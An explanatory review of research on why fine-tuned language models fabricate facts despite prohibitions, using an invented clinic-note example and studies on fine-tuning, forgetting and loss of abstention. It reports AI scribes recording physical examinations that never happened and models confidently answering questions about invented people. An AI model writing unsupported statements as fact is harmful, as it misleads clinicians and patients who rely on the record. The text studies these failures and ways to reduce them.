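# Fine-tuned language models that invent facts when told not to

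## What counts as an invented fact, and how a model comes to write one

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting it one piece at a time. Hospitals, law firms and research groups often take a general model, train it further on documents from their own field, and have it draft documents, such as a clinic note from a recorded consultation. Many also instruct the model not to invent anything. The models sometimes invent things anyway, and it is not obvious whether the cause is the further training, the instruction, or the original model.

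In a hypothetical telephone consultation, a patient describes three days of coughing. The doctor asks about fever and breathlessness, recommends rest and fluids, and asks the patient to ring back if things get worse. A language model receives the transcript with a prompt, the written input that sets its task. The prompt includes two instructions that Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) gave to OpenAI's GPT-4 in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. The first is "DO NOT ADD any content that isn't specifically mentioned IN THE TRANSCRIPT", and the second is to write "NOT MENTIONED" where there is nothing to report. The finished note in this example contains the line "Chest: lungs clear", although nobody listened to the patient's chest and the transcript never mentions an examination.

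The example is made up, but this kind of failure has happened in practice. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which are programs that draft notes from consultations, and found that two of them had recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. *AI scribes in practice* (2025), a page from the Australian medical insurer Avant, quotes a doctor whose scribe "made up a whole neurological exam".

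The line about the lungs may be false, since a stethoscope might have picked up crackles. Even if it is true, the transcript doesn't support it. It also breaks the prompt's instruction not to add anything. In slightly different cases, some of these three failures would occur without the others.

| Case | False about the world? | Unsupported by the transcript? | Breach of the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
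| "Lungs clear"; nobody listened, and the lungs crackle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Lungs clear"; nobody listened, and the lungs happen to be clear | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Lungs clear"; nobody listened, but the prompt allows standard normal findings | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| The patient misremembers a dose, and the note copies it | Yes | No | No |
| An accurate note in full sentences, where the prompt asked for bullet points | No | No | Yes |

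In the second row, writing that the lungs are clear is a problem even if they are, though people tend to resist this. A later reader will take the line as a sign that somebody listened. If the cough gets worse, the next doctor will compare the new findings with a baseline that never existed.

A statement is unsupported if the source record does not back it up, even if it is true. The source record is the transcript, chart or other material the document is to be written from. Fabrication means presenting an unsupported statement as fact. If the record contains no lung examination, "Lungs clear" is a fabrication, whereas "not examined, lungs probably clear" is a guess that the reader can recognise as one. Some sources use narrower definitions. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a tutorial for medical model builders, reserves "fabrication" for entirely false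 information or nonexistent facts, which would exclude unsupported statements that happen to be true. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that a sound clinical inference should not count as an error.

The literature more often uses the word "hallucination", which covers nearly everything in the table. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, applied it to any part of a summary that the document does not support. One of their examples is a news summary that correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article gives no year. They were willing to accept such additions when true, which seems reasonable for news but much less so for a medical record. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, use the word for factually incorrect output, so the correct "2016" would not count. Bang, Ji and colleagues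 (2025), in *HalluLens*, compare the output with the model's input and training data instead of with the world. By their definition, a model hallucinates if it answers "Paris" when given a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also counts conflict with the input instructions as a hallucination, and *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* lists failure to follow instructions as one of seven kinds of medical hallucination.

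Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the confusion about what counts as a hallucination to researchers not stating what they check a model's answers against. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that a fictional character has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would check the reply against the passage and mark it wrong, while someone who studies general knowledge would check it against the world and mark it right. A claim to have cut hallucinations by 40% therefore means little without a statement of what the answers were checked against and which source takes priority when the document and the world conflict.

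Instead of fabricating, a model can abstain, which means stating that the information is missing or unknown, as in "Chest examination: not mentioned." Surveys often use the term more widely. *Know Your Limits* (2024) includes refusals on grounds of harm, and also describes partial abstention, in which a model declines to answer and then guesses. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) ties abstention to queries that nobody can reliably resolve, which is closer to what a clinic note needs. If the source record mentions no examination, a note with no examination line contains neither a fabrication nor an abstention. The missing line isn't an omission either, because an omission leaves out something important that the source record contains.

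A fabrication rate is the share of statements, fields or documents that contain a fabrication, and the choice of unit can change the rate greatly. If each of 20 fields in a note had an independent 1% chance of containing a fabrication, the expected rate would be 1% for fields but about 18% for notes, since 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

### What training does to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score $z$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

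$$p(w \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The program then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole phrase $s$, given an input $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, $\prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$, where $s_{<i}$ is the tokens of the phrase already written.

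This procedure never checks whether an examination took place. The transcript affects the scores because it is part of $x$, but what the model learned from earlier text affects them too, and in notes about coughs, "clear" very often follows "Chest:". The doctor in Avant's account guessed something similar, that the scribe had extrapolated statistically from one or two findings the doctor had described.

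Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the starting model, on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The starting model may already have gone through several rounds of training, including training to follow instructions. Fine-tuning on the text or tasks of a single field, such as medicine, produces a domain model.

In supervised fine-tuning each example contains the answer to imitate, for instance a transcript $x$ and the note $y$ that a doctor wrote from the visit. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its scores, so as to reduce

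$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Under this formula, training raises the probability of each token of the doctor's note, given the transcript and the note so far, whether or not the transcript supports that token. Maynez and colleagues made this point about summarisers, writing that training of this kind "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful". If many doctors in the training set listened to a chest without commenting aloud and then wrote "lungs clear", their notes were accurate, but a model trained on them learns to write the phrase when the transcript offers no basis for it. Examples that record a finding as "not mentioned" when it is absent from the transcript discourage this. Fine-tuning could therefore plausibly raise or lower fabrication, depending largely on the examples.

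Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Many organisations therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues published in 2021. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the correction has rank 8, then $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in $W$. LoRA restricts how the model can change but keeps the same objective, so it does not by itself favour supported statements. It is useful for research because switching the correction off restores the starting model exactly.

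In preference training, people or another model choose between two outputs for the same input, and training makes the chosen output more probable relative to the rejected one. In one common version, a separate "reward model" first learns to predict these choices, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Whether this discourages fabrication depends on what the judges check. A judge who doesn't read the transcript will probably prefer the note whose examination looks complete.

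### Why an instruction does not block an output

Writing a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The organisation that deploys a model usually puts its standing instructions in a system prompt, a block of text that the program places before the user's input. This is a natural place for a prohibition, meaning an explicit instruction not to invent, infer or add information. The network processes the prohibition as part of the input text $x$, along with the transcript. The prohibition influences the output because the model was trained earlier on many instructions followed by outputs that complied with them.

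A prohibition therefore works by changing token scores. Suppose, for illustration, that "clear" has a probability of 0.80 after "Chest:" without the prohibition and 0.02 with it, with most of the remainder going to "not mentioned". A program that draws tokens at random would still write "clear" in about 20 of every 1,000 such notes. The softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero to a token with a finite score. A program that always takes the most probable token would write "not mentioned" here, but a mention of a stethoscope in the next transcript might make "clear" the most probable token again. Many systems also discard the least probable tokens before drawing, but this filters tokens by probability, not by whether the transcript supports them, and an unsupported phrase can be very probable.

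Other parts of the prompt also affect these scores. One of the prompts that Asgari and colleagues printed bans additions but also tells the model to always document whether or not drug allergies are present. If nobody mentioned allergies in the consultation, the model can follow both instructions by writing that they were not discussed. Writing "no known allergies" would also appear to follow the second instruction, but it would add a fact that nobody stated.

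Blocking an output takes something outside the prompt. A program can remove tokens from the vocabulary before the model picks one, check the finished note against the source and reject it, or keep the model away from the task. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a hospital system whose model, during development, sometimes produced an average body temperature that the record did not contain. The developers rewrote the prompts to prohibit new values and inferences, and required nurses to check every note. They still judged the remaining risk unacceptable, so they had the software display the vital signs directly, without using the model. The paper reports no comparison with and without the prohibition, so we don't know how much it helped.

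### Two meanings of "confident"

Most people would call "Lungs clear" a confident statement. They might mean that the model gave those words a high probability. Simhi and colleagues describe this probability as the simplest estimate of certainty. Or they might mean that the wording is assertive, which *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) calls external certainty and defines without regard to the model's internal scores. Researchers can measure it by having a second model grade the text, as in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), where 0.0 stands for hesitant language and 1.0 for language that leaves no room for doubt.

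How certain a model's text sounds can differ from how much probability the model gave its words. If "clear" has a probability of 0.35 and the next most likely word has 0.33, the model may write "lungs clear", and the text won't show how close the choice was. Clinical notes make this worse because they are terse and seldom hedged. A model can also assign a very high probability to every word of "the lungs may be clear".

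Measuring the probability is harder than it sounds, because one claim can take many forms. Suppose that "lungs clear" has a probability of 0.4, "chest clear" 0.3 and "clear on auscultation" 0.2. No single phrase reaches one half, yet the model will make the same claim nine times in ten. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, handle this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning $m$, and adding up the probabilities within each group:

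$$P(m \mid x) = \sum_{s \text{ with meaning } m} P(s \mid x)$$

Here $P(s \mid x)$ is the probability of a whole answer, calculated as before by multiplying its token probabilities. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings, and a high value indicates low confidence. Zhang and colleagues also ask models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. This rating is also generated text, although it looks like a readout of the internal probability, and they class it with the wording.

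Even a probability of 0.9 for "clear" reflects which words tend to follow which, not a 90% chance that this patient's lungs are clear. Simhi and colleagues further divide confident errors by whether the model has the correct answer in its weights. That distinction suits general-knowledge questions, but it doesn't really apply to the telephone consultation, because no training text could have contained the result of an examination that never happened.

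### Evidence about training and evidence about instructions

This raises the questions, for anyone who deploys such a model, of when fine-tuning makes confident fabrication more or less common, what an explicit prohibition changes, and how to measure both effects in settings where a false entry may hurt somebody.

The effects of training and instructions need different comparisons. To test the effect of training, researchers can give the starting model and the fine-tuned model the same source records and prompt. To test the effect of instructions, they can run a single model with and without the prohibition on inventing facts, keeping everything else the same. If a hospital replaces a general model with a domain model and adds a prohibition on the same day, it may see fewer fabrications, but it won't know which change reduced them.

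Researchers also can't work out the combined effect of fine-tuning and a prohibition by adding up results from separate studies of each. Models learn to follow prohibitions through training, so later fine-tuning may make them more or less likely to comply. A prohibition that works well on the original model may have little effect after fine-tuning. Testing this requires varying both the training and the instruction in the same experiment, and few experiments have done this.

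## Models that lose known facts while learning new ones

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own documents often wants to add facts, such as the names of local clinics or the drugs it stocks. This training can make the model get facts wrong that it used to get right. After enough training on new places, a model that used to place Milan in Italy may place it in Greece, and the wording of the answer won't show that it is wrong.

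The experiments on this effect vary only the training, and none tests an instruction not to invent facts. Most use "hallucination" narrowly, to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer correctly before fine-tuning. The model in these experiments answers from memory, without a source record, but the same kind of error could appear in a clinic note. For example, a patient might mention a tablet by its brand name, and the model might write down the active ingredient from memory.

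### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

Several researchers had conjectured that a model trained to state facts it doesn't know will learn to make things up more generally. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by controlling how many training examples contained facts new to the model.

To find out which facts were new to the starting model, Google's PaLM 2-S, the researchers tested it on questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns Wikidata entries into questions like "Where is Paris located?" They asked each question in ten different prompts, each beginning with four solved questions of the same kind. For each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 answers drawn at random, 170 per question in all, and used them to sort the facts into four categories.

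| Category | Most probable answer | Randomly drawn answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Correct in some prompts | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County |

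The Unknown label could be wrong, since a model might hold a fact but not produce it in any of the 170 attempts. This seems to be rare. After fine-tuning, none of the models that Gekhman and colleagues checked for this answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

They then built training sets of 6,142 questions each, varying the share of Unknown facts from none to all but keeping the same mix of question types. Training ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the set. The test questions shared no people, places or answers with the training questions, so a fine-tuned model could answer them only with knowledge the starting model already had. A fine-tuned model that scored lower than another was therefore making less use of that knowledge.

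### Slow learning, then a steady loss

The models learned the known examples quickly and the Unknown ones much more slowly. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten epochs, when a model could reproduce most of the known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. The Unknown examples probably took longer because they require more change to the model. If the right answer already has a high probability, training mainly has to teach the format of the reply, and the same adjustment helps with every question. But learning that Benedict is in Hubbard County doesn't help a model learn Scott McGrew's profession, so it has to store each Unknown fact separately.

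Unknown examples did almost no harm until the models learned them. At their best epoch, models trained on a mixed set scored about the same as models trained on only its known facts. With further training, the mixed-set models fell behind, and the gap widened with the share of Unknown facts. Models trained equally long on known facts lost very little, so the length of training doesn't explain the drop. When the training set contained only Unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the best epoch to 55.8% at the end of training.

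A simple linear formula fits the results from all the training sets and epochs well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far, and accuracy is in percent. Test accuracy is 0.83 percentage points lower for every 10% of the training set that consists of Unknown examples the model has learned. All the scores are low because about a third of the test questions were Unknown to the starting model.

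The models also got worse at answering types of questions that were not in the training set. For example, models that had learned where unfamiliar places are located got worse at identifying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had learned a general behaviour of answering without any basis.

Fine-tuning also helped in some cases. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave a test accuracy of 43.6%, while training on HighlyKnown facts gave 40.5%, and nearly all of the gain came from other MaybeKnown questions. The training apparently made the model better at recalling facts that it had previously gotten right only some of the time.

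### Training with and without new facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on openly available models, mainly a version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters (weights). They trained it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, such as which country a place is in or which language a book is written in. They measured the loss of known facts using a separate group of HighlyKnown facts that they had left out of training.

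Accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93% within the first two epochs, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell as the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off at 78% once the model had learned them. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the Unknown facts, there was no such fall, and accuracy ended at 95.8%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended at 85–86% with the Unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

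Accuracy fell further on facts that the model knew less securely, dropping from about 64% to 43% on held-out MaybeKnown questions. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts, however, stayed near its starting point of roughly 15% when the training set included new facts. It fell to 4–5% when the model trained only on HighlyKnown facts. Removing every unfamiliar fact from a training set therefore protects what the model knows well, but may reduce its accuracy on what it barely knows.

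### Three explanations and a test with invented places

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The first is that supervised fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every question, even when it has no basis for an answer, so it may learn to guess more and abstain less. New facts of any kind should then do similar harm. The second is that the model has limited capacity and new facts push out old ones, in which case the harm should depend on how many facts it has to store. The third is that new facts interfere with old facts about similar things, because the network represents similar names in similar ways. A new fact about a place with a city-like name should then damage the model's recall of facts about cities, while a new fact about a random string should do little damage.

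To separate these, the researchers invented places and assigned each one a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the possible answers and the training procedure were the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned all the invented facts either way. With a million name-like places, accuracy on real places fell 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it never fell by more than about 4 points, even with a million places.

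Kaplan and colleagues also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place name with random pieces. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the network's internal vectors for the invented names matched those for real cities, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss of accuracy on held-out facts |
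|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Changing the answers made little difference. With a million facts to learn, the model lost 38 to 41 points when the subjects were name-like places and about 4 when they were random identifiers, whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels.

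This is strong evidence against limited capacity, since the model stored a million facts about random identifiers while forgetting little. It is weaker evidence against copied behaviour, because a habit of guessing could also spread between similar names. A model that learned to guess after city-like names would do worse on real cities, while one that learned to guess after "Loc_" would not. Kaplan and colleagues say only that a purely behavioural explanation is hard to reconcile with the results, which seems right. All their invented facts were about which country a place is in, so the results don't explain why Gekhman and colleagues' models got worse at question types they hadn't trained on.

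The result also matters for testing, because a developer who checked for forgetting by teaching a model facts about random codes would miss most of the forgetting that real names could cause. Gekhman and colleagues had avoided invented facts because they worried that these would behave differently from real ones.

### How Greece can overtake Italy

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simplified picture of the network's factual memory as a single matrix, $W$. Each place $x$ has a key $k_x$, the vector that represents its name inside the network, and each country $y$ has an output vector $u_y$. If $f(x)$ is the country stored for place $x$, the memory is a sum with one term for each stored fact:

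$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top$$

When the question is about Milan, the network multiplies $W$ by Milan's key and compares the result with each country's output vector. This gives every country a score:

$$s_y(\text{Milan}) = u_y^\top W k_{\text{Milan}} = \sum_x \langle u_y, u_{f(x)}\rangle\,\langle k_x, k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions and zero when they are at right angles. If all the keys were at right angles, only Milan's entry would affect the answer. In practice they aren't, so the entries for other places affect it too.

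Suppose the model now trains on "Bergadena is in Greece". The loss is $-\log p(\text{Greece})$. One training step raises the score of Greece for Bergadena and lowers the other countries' scores in proportion to their current probabilities. The memory changes by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u})\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $\bar{u}$ is the average of the countries' output vectors, weighted by their current probabilities for Bergadena. Milan's key goes through the same matrix, so Milan's scores change as well:

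$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\,k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two names' keys. If both keys have length 1 and the overlap is 0.7, the score for Greece rises 70% as much for Milan as it does for Bergadena. If the overlap is close to zero, Milan's scores hardly change.

A single step is unlikely to change the answer, because Italy starts with a lead, $m$, over the next country. Thousands of new facts might. They push towards different countries and partly cancel, much as random steps to the left and right do, so the typical disturbance grows with the square root of a sum:

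$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \rho_j^2$$

Here $M$ is the number of new places and $\rho_j$ is the overlap between the $j$-th of them and Milan. With $d$ entries in each key, the chance of losing the fact is roughly

$$\Pr(\text{Milan forgotten}) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right)$$

for some decreasing function $g$. More new facts, more overlap and a higher learning rate all make forgetting more likely, and a larger lead makes it less likely. The effect of the lead would explain why MaybeKnown facts suffer more than HighlyKnown ones.

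The derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed and that every new fact has a different answer, but in the experiments the keys move and countries repeat. The vectors for held-out places drifted by about 11% during training on name-like places and by about 5% during training on random identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, and even those predictions require some care. If the similarities in the table were the overlaps, $S$ would be at least 200,000 for a million random identifiers and at most 10,000 for ten thousand name-like places. The identifiers should then do more harm, but they caused a drop of about 4 points at most, compared with 10.3 for the names. Perhaps much of the measured similarity is common to everything the network represents, and the overlap that matters is far smaller. The formula gives a plausible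 reason why resemblance matters, but it can't predict how many facts a model will lose.

### Where the damage occurs

Most current language models alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, for example from a person's name to where the answer will go. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and earlier research suggests that they store much of a model's factual knowledge.

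In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model (44 million parameters) from scratch on biographies of invented people, so they knew what it had seen. When they fine-tuned it on biographies of new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new training data reduced the final loss but didn't prevent the early collapse. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in the original training didn't cause this collapse, and it raised accuracy on them from around 50% to nearly 70%.

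Zucchet and colleagues also measured confidence, meaning the probability a model gives its answer. When a model predicts the university of a person it has never seen, it does best to give each university a probability that matches how common it is. Their model did this early in its original training. Once it began to recall individual people, it also made confident wrong predictions about unfamiliar ones, though it was less confident in these than in its correct answers about familiar people. Zucchet and colleagues call this overconfidence "hallucination", and the model already showed it before fine-tuning.

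The attention patterns stayed stable during fine-tuning, and a tiny network with no attention layers showed the same collapse. Zucchet and colleagues concluded that new facts mostly corrupt the memories in the feed-forward layers.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject, and taught 2,000 of them to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes. When the birth-year questions were all about unfamiliar people, the model's accuracy on familiar people's birth years was 25.2%, compared with 54.9% when all the training questions were about familiar people. Its accuracy on death years fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%. A 32-billion-parameter model lost about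 three quarters of its accuracy on the affected attribute.

The harm was much smaller when the affected category still included some familiar people, even with the same number of unfamiliar ones. The overall share of new facts can therefore be a poor guide to the risk, because a training set of mostly familiar material might still include one category, such as a hospital's internal clinic codes, in which everything is new.

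As the share of unfamiliar people rose, Dang and colleagues' model paid less attention to the name in the question. To test whether this caused the errors, they added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values, and the model made fewer errors. But on real-world questions, the penalty improved accuracy even though attention to the names fell further. Dang and colleagues' explanation is that the penalty also suppresses the extra attention to names that training on familiar facts normally produces. That may be correct, but the evidence that reduced attention causes the errors is still incomplete.

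Their results on how errors spread between tasks fit better with the experiment on invented places. After the model trained on one reasoning task with unfamiliar people, its performance dropped by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as "even number" instead of "odd number". It dropped by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. Gekhman and colleagues' questions all opened with the same instruction, so shared wording may have caused some of the damage to question types outside their training set.

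Dang and colleagues also found that much of the loss was reversible. They trained a model on unfamiliar facts and then on a final batch of familiar ones, which made up 20% of the data. The model became nearly as accurate on the test facts as one trained only on familiar material, even though the final batch didn't include those test facts. Shuffling the same data together worked less well. The model must still have held the facts it had stopped producing. This is compatible with the matrix picture, in which Milan's entry remains but Greece scores higher than Italy.

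### Ways to keep the old facts

The simplest remedies are to stop training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks, or to remove Unknown facts from the training set. Stopping early takes little compute, but leaves most of the new facts unlearned. Removing Unknown facts requires many trial answers from the model to test whether it knows each fact, and it isn't obvious how to apply the method to a long document that mixes familiar and unfamiliar statements.

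Kaplan and colleagues tried freezing part of the network, so that training could change only some of the weights. They also tried self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the model acts as a teacher and the model in training, the student, pays a penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions. These are the final results for the smallest model:

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
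|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training of all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64, on all layers | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary training, known facts only | None to learn | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers preserved the old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. That would suit an organisation that wants the model to write documents in a particular format, but not one that needs it to learn a list of drugs. In the larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one of the weight matrices in each attention layer.

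For self-distillation, they first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy as the teacher. Training then continued on known and new facts together, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_j^{\text{teacher}}}{\tau}\right)\Big\|\;\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_j^{\text{student}}}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

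$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $z_j$ are the scores at token position $j$, and $T$ is the number of positions. The function $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \log(p_v/q_v)$ measures how far the student's probabilities $q$ are from the teacher's probabilities $p$, and is zero when they match. The weight $\lambda$ was 1. The temperature $\tau$ was 0.5, which concentrates the comparison on the most probable tokens.

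The student can still learn new facts even though the loss penalizes it for disagreeing with a teacher that lacks them. For a one-token answer, and assuming a temperature of 1 for simplicity, the loss is smallest when the student puts half its probability on "Greece" and spreads the other half as the teacher would. Greece becomes the leading answer for Bergadena, but the other countries keep much of their probability, whereas ordinary training would push them towards zero.

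Penalizing changes to the weights worked less well than self-distillation. Keeping the weights close to an earlier copy's left held-out accuracy at 80.9%. In the matrix picture, this may be because a weight penalty treats all changes of the same size alike, while self-distillation acts directly on the scores that decide between Italy and Greece. In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, a penalty on only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens cut the loss from about 10 points to 3. A penalty on 76 random tokens had no effect.

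Kaplan and colleagues then tried both remedies on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. They trained on 15,000 examples and tested the model on 229 HighlyKnown questions, 82% of which the starting model answered correctly. Accuracy was 79.5% after ordinary training, 85.2% after self-distillation, and 86.0% after attention-only training. Ordinary training therefore lowered accuracy by 2.6 points from the starting model, or about six questions. Kaplan and colleagues report a loss of 7.4 points because they measure from a peak of 86.9% partway through training. The remedies seem to help on ordinary instruction data, though ordinary training did much less damage here than in the experiments with thousands of new facts.

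They also had another model compare each model's outputs with reference responses to 200 instructions. It preferred the starting model's output 38.8% of the time, the ordinarily trained model's 50.5%, the self-distilled model's 52.3% and the attention-only model's 47.2%. Repeated runs differed by a point or two, so the gap between self-distillation and ordinary training is too small to show which is better.

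Other researchers use "self-distillation" for methods in which the teacher is the same model with the correct answer in its prompt. Models trained this way don't always learn new material well. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, which trains the student on its own attempted answers. On a task that involved calling software tools, it lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 52.6% to 35.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 66.0%. Their own version, which trains on the correct answers instead, raised it to 67.0%.

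### From remembered facts to documents

The largest model in these experiments whose size is public has 32 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 10 billion. The basic effect appeared at every size tested, but the problems with attention-only training indicate that the remedies may not work at other sizes. The tests are also mostly short questions with one correct answer. A model that has forgotten where Milan is might still summarise a consultation in Milan accurately, because the transcript contains the facts.

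*MixSD* (2026) includes a test closer to that situation. Models were taught facts about invented people and places, then asked about them with the correct statements in the prompt among 50 distracting ones. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters answered every question correctly. After ordinary fine-tuning it answered 9% correctly, even though it could recite 99% of the facts without the prompt. An 8-billion-parameter model dropped from 98% to 77%, but a 4-billion-parameter one improved from 84% to 96%. So fine-tuning on facts can also damage a model's ability to use text in its prompt, though not in every model. The smallest model also lost most of its general ability, with its average score on five mathematics, programming and knowledge tests falling from 56.5% to 14.3%.

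*MixSD*'s remedy is to build the training answers token by token, choosing at random between what the starting model would write with and without the new fact in its prompt. With an even mix, the 8-billion-parameter model learned 97% of the new facts. When the statements were in the prompt, it scored 98%, the same as before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. Zhu and colleagues measured this with IFEval, a standard test of instruction-following, before and after training on the tool-calling task. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 53.3% to 40.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 38.5% with their method, which learned the new task better. They didn't test whether the models obeyed instructions not to invent facts.

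## Models that stop saying they do not know

Fine-tuning can also make a model stop abstaining on questions it never had an answer to. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Make It Up*, asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model when Jaime Vasquez, an invented author, had recognised his inclination towards writing. The model replied that it couldn't find any information on him. After they fine-tuned it on invented facts about other subjects, it answered the same question with "16".

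The experiments on this loss of abstention vary the training, and none compares the same model with and without a prohibition.

### Training on answers the model could not have known

The usual explanation is that a model trained on answers it could not have known learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. The Decoder reported one of his examples, in which the training set pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the correct answer, "Solo". If the film never appeared in the model's original training data, the model has no basis for that answer, but fine-tuning still makes the answer more probable.

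*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) describes two possible results. The model might memorise this one answer, which Goldberg considered harmless, although later experiments on interference between facts suggest otherwise. Or it might generalise, and learn to give a plausible answer whenever a question has this form. The people who write the examples can't easily prevent this, because they don't know which facts the model has stored. Training on a stronger model's answers has the same problem, and can also teach the weaker model to abstain when it knows an answer that the stronger model doesn't.

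Goldberg limited the argument to questions that a model answers from memory, and thought supervised training worked well when the answer is in a supplied text. Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) made an earlier version of the argument without this limit. A model may imitate a person who has seen things that the model's input leaves out. It then learns to guess the missing information and to act as confidently as that person. The doctor who listens to a chest in silence and writes "lungs clear" has information that the model lacks, so Gao's version is more relevant to clinical notes.

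### The best blind guess

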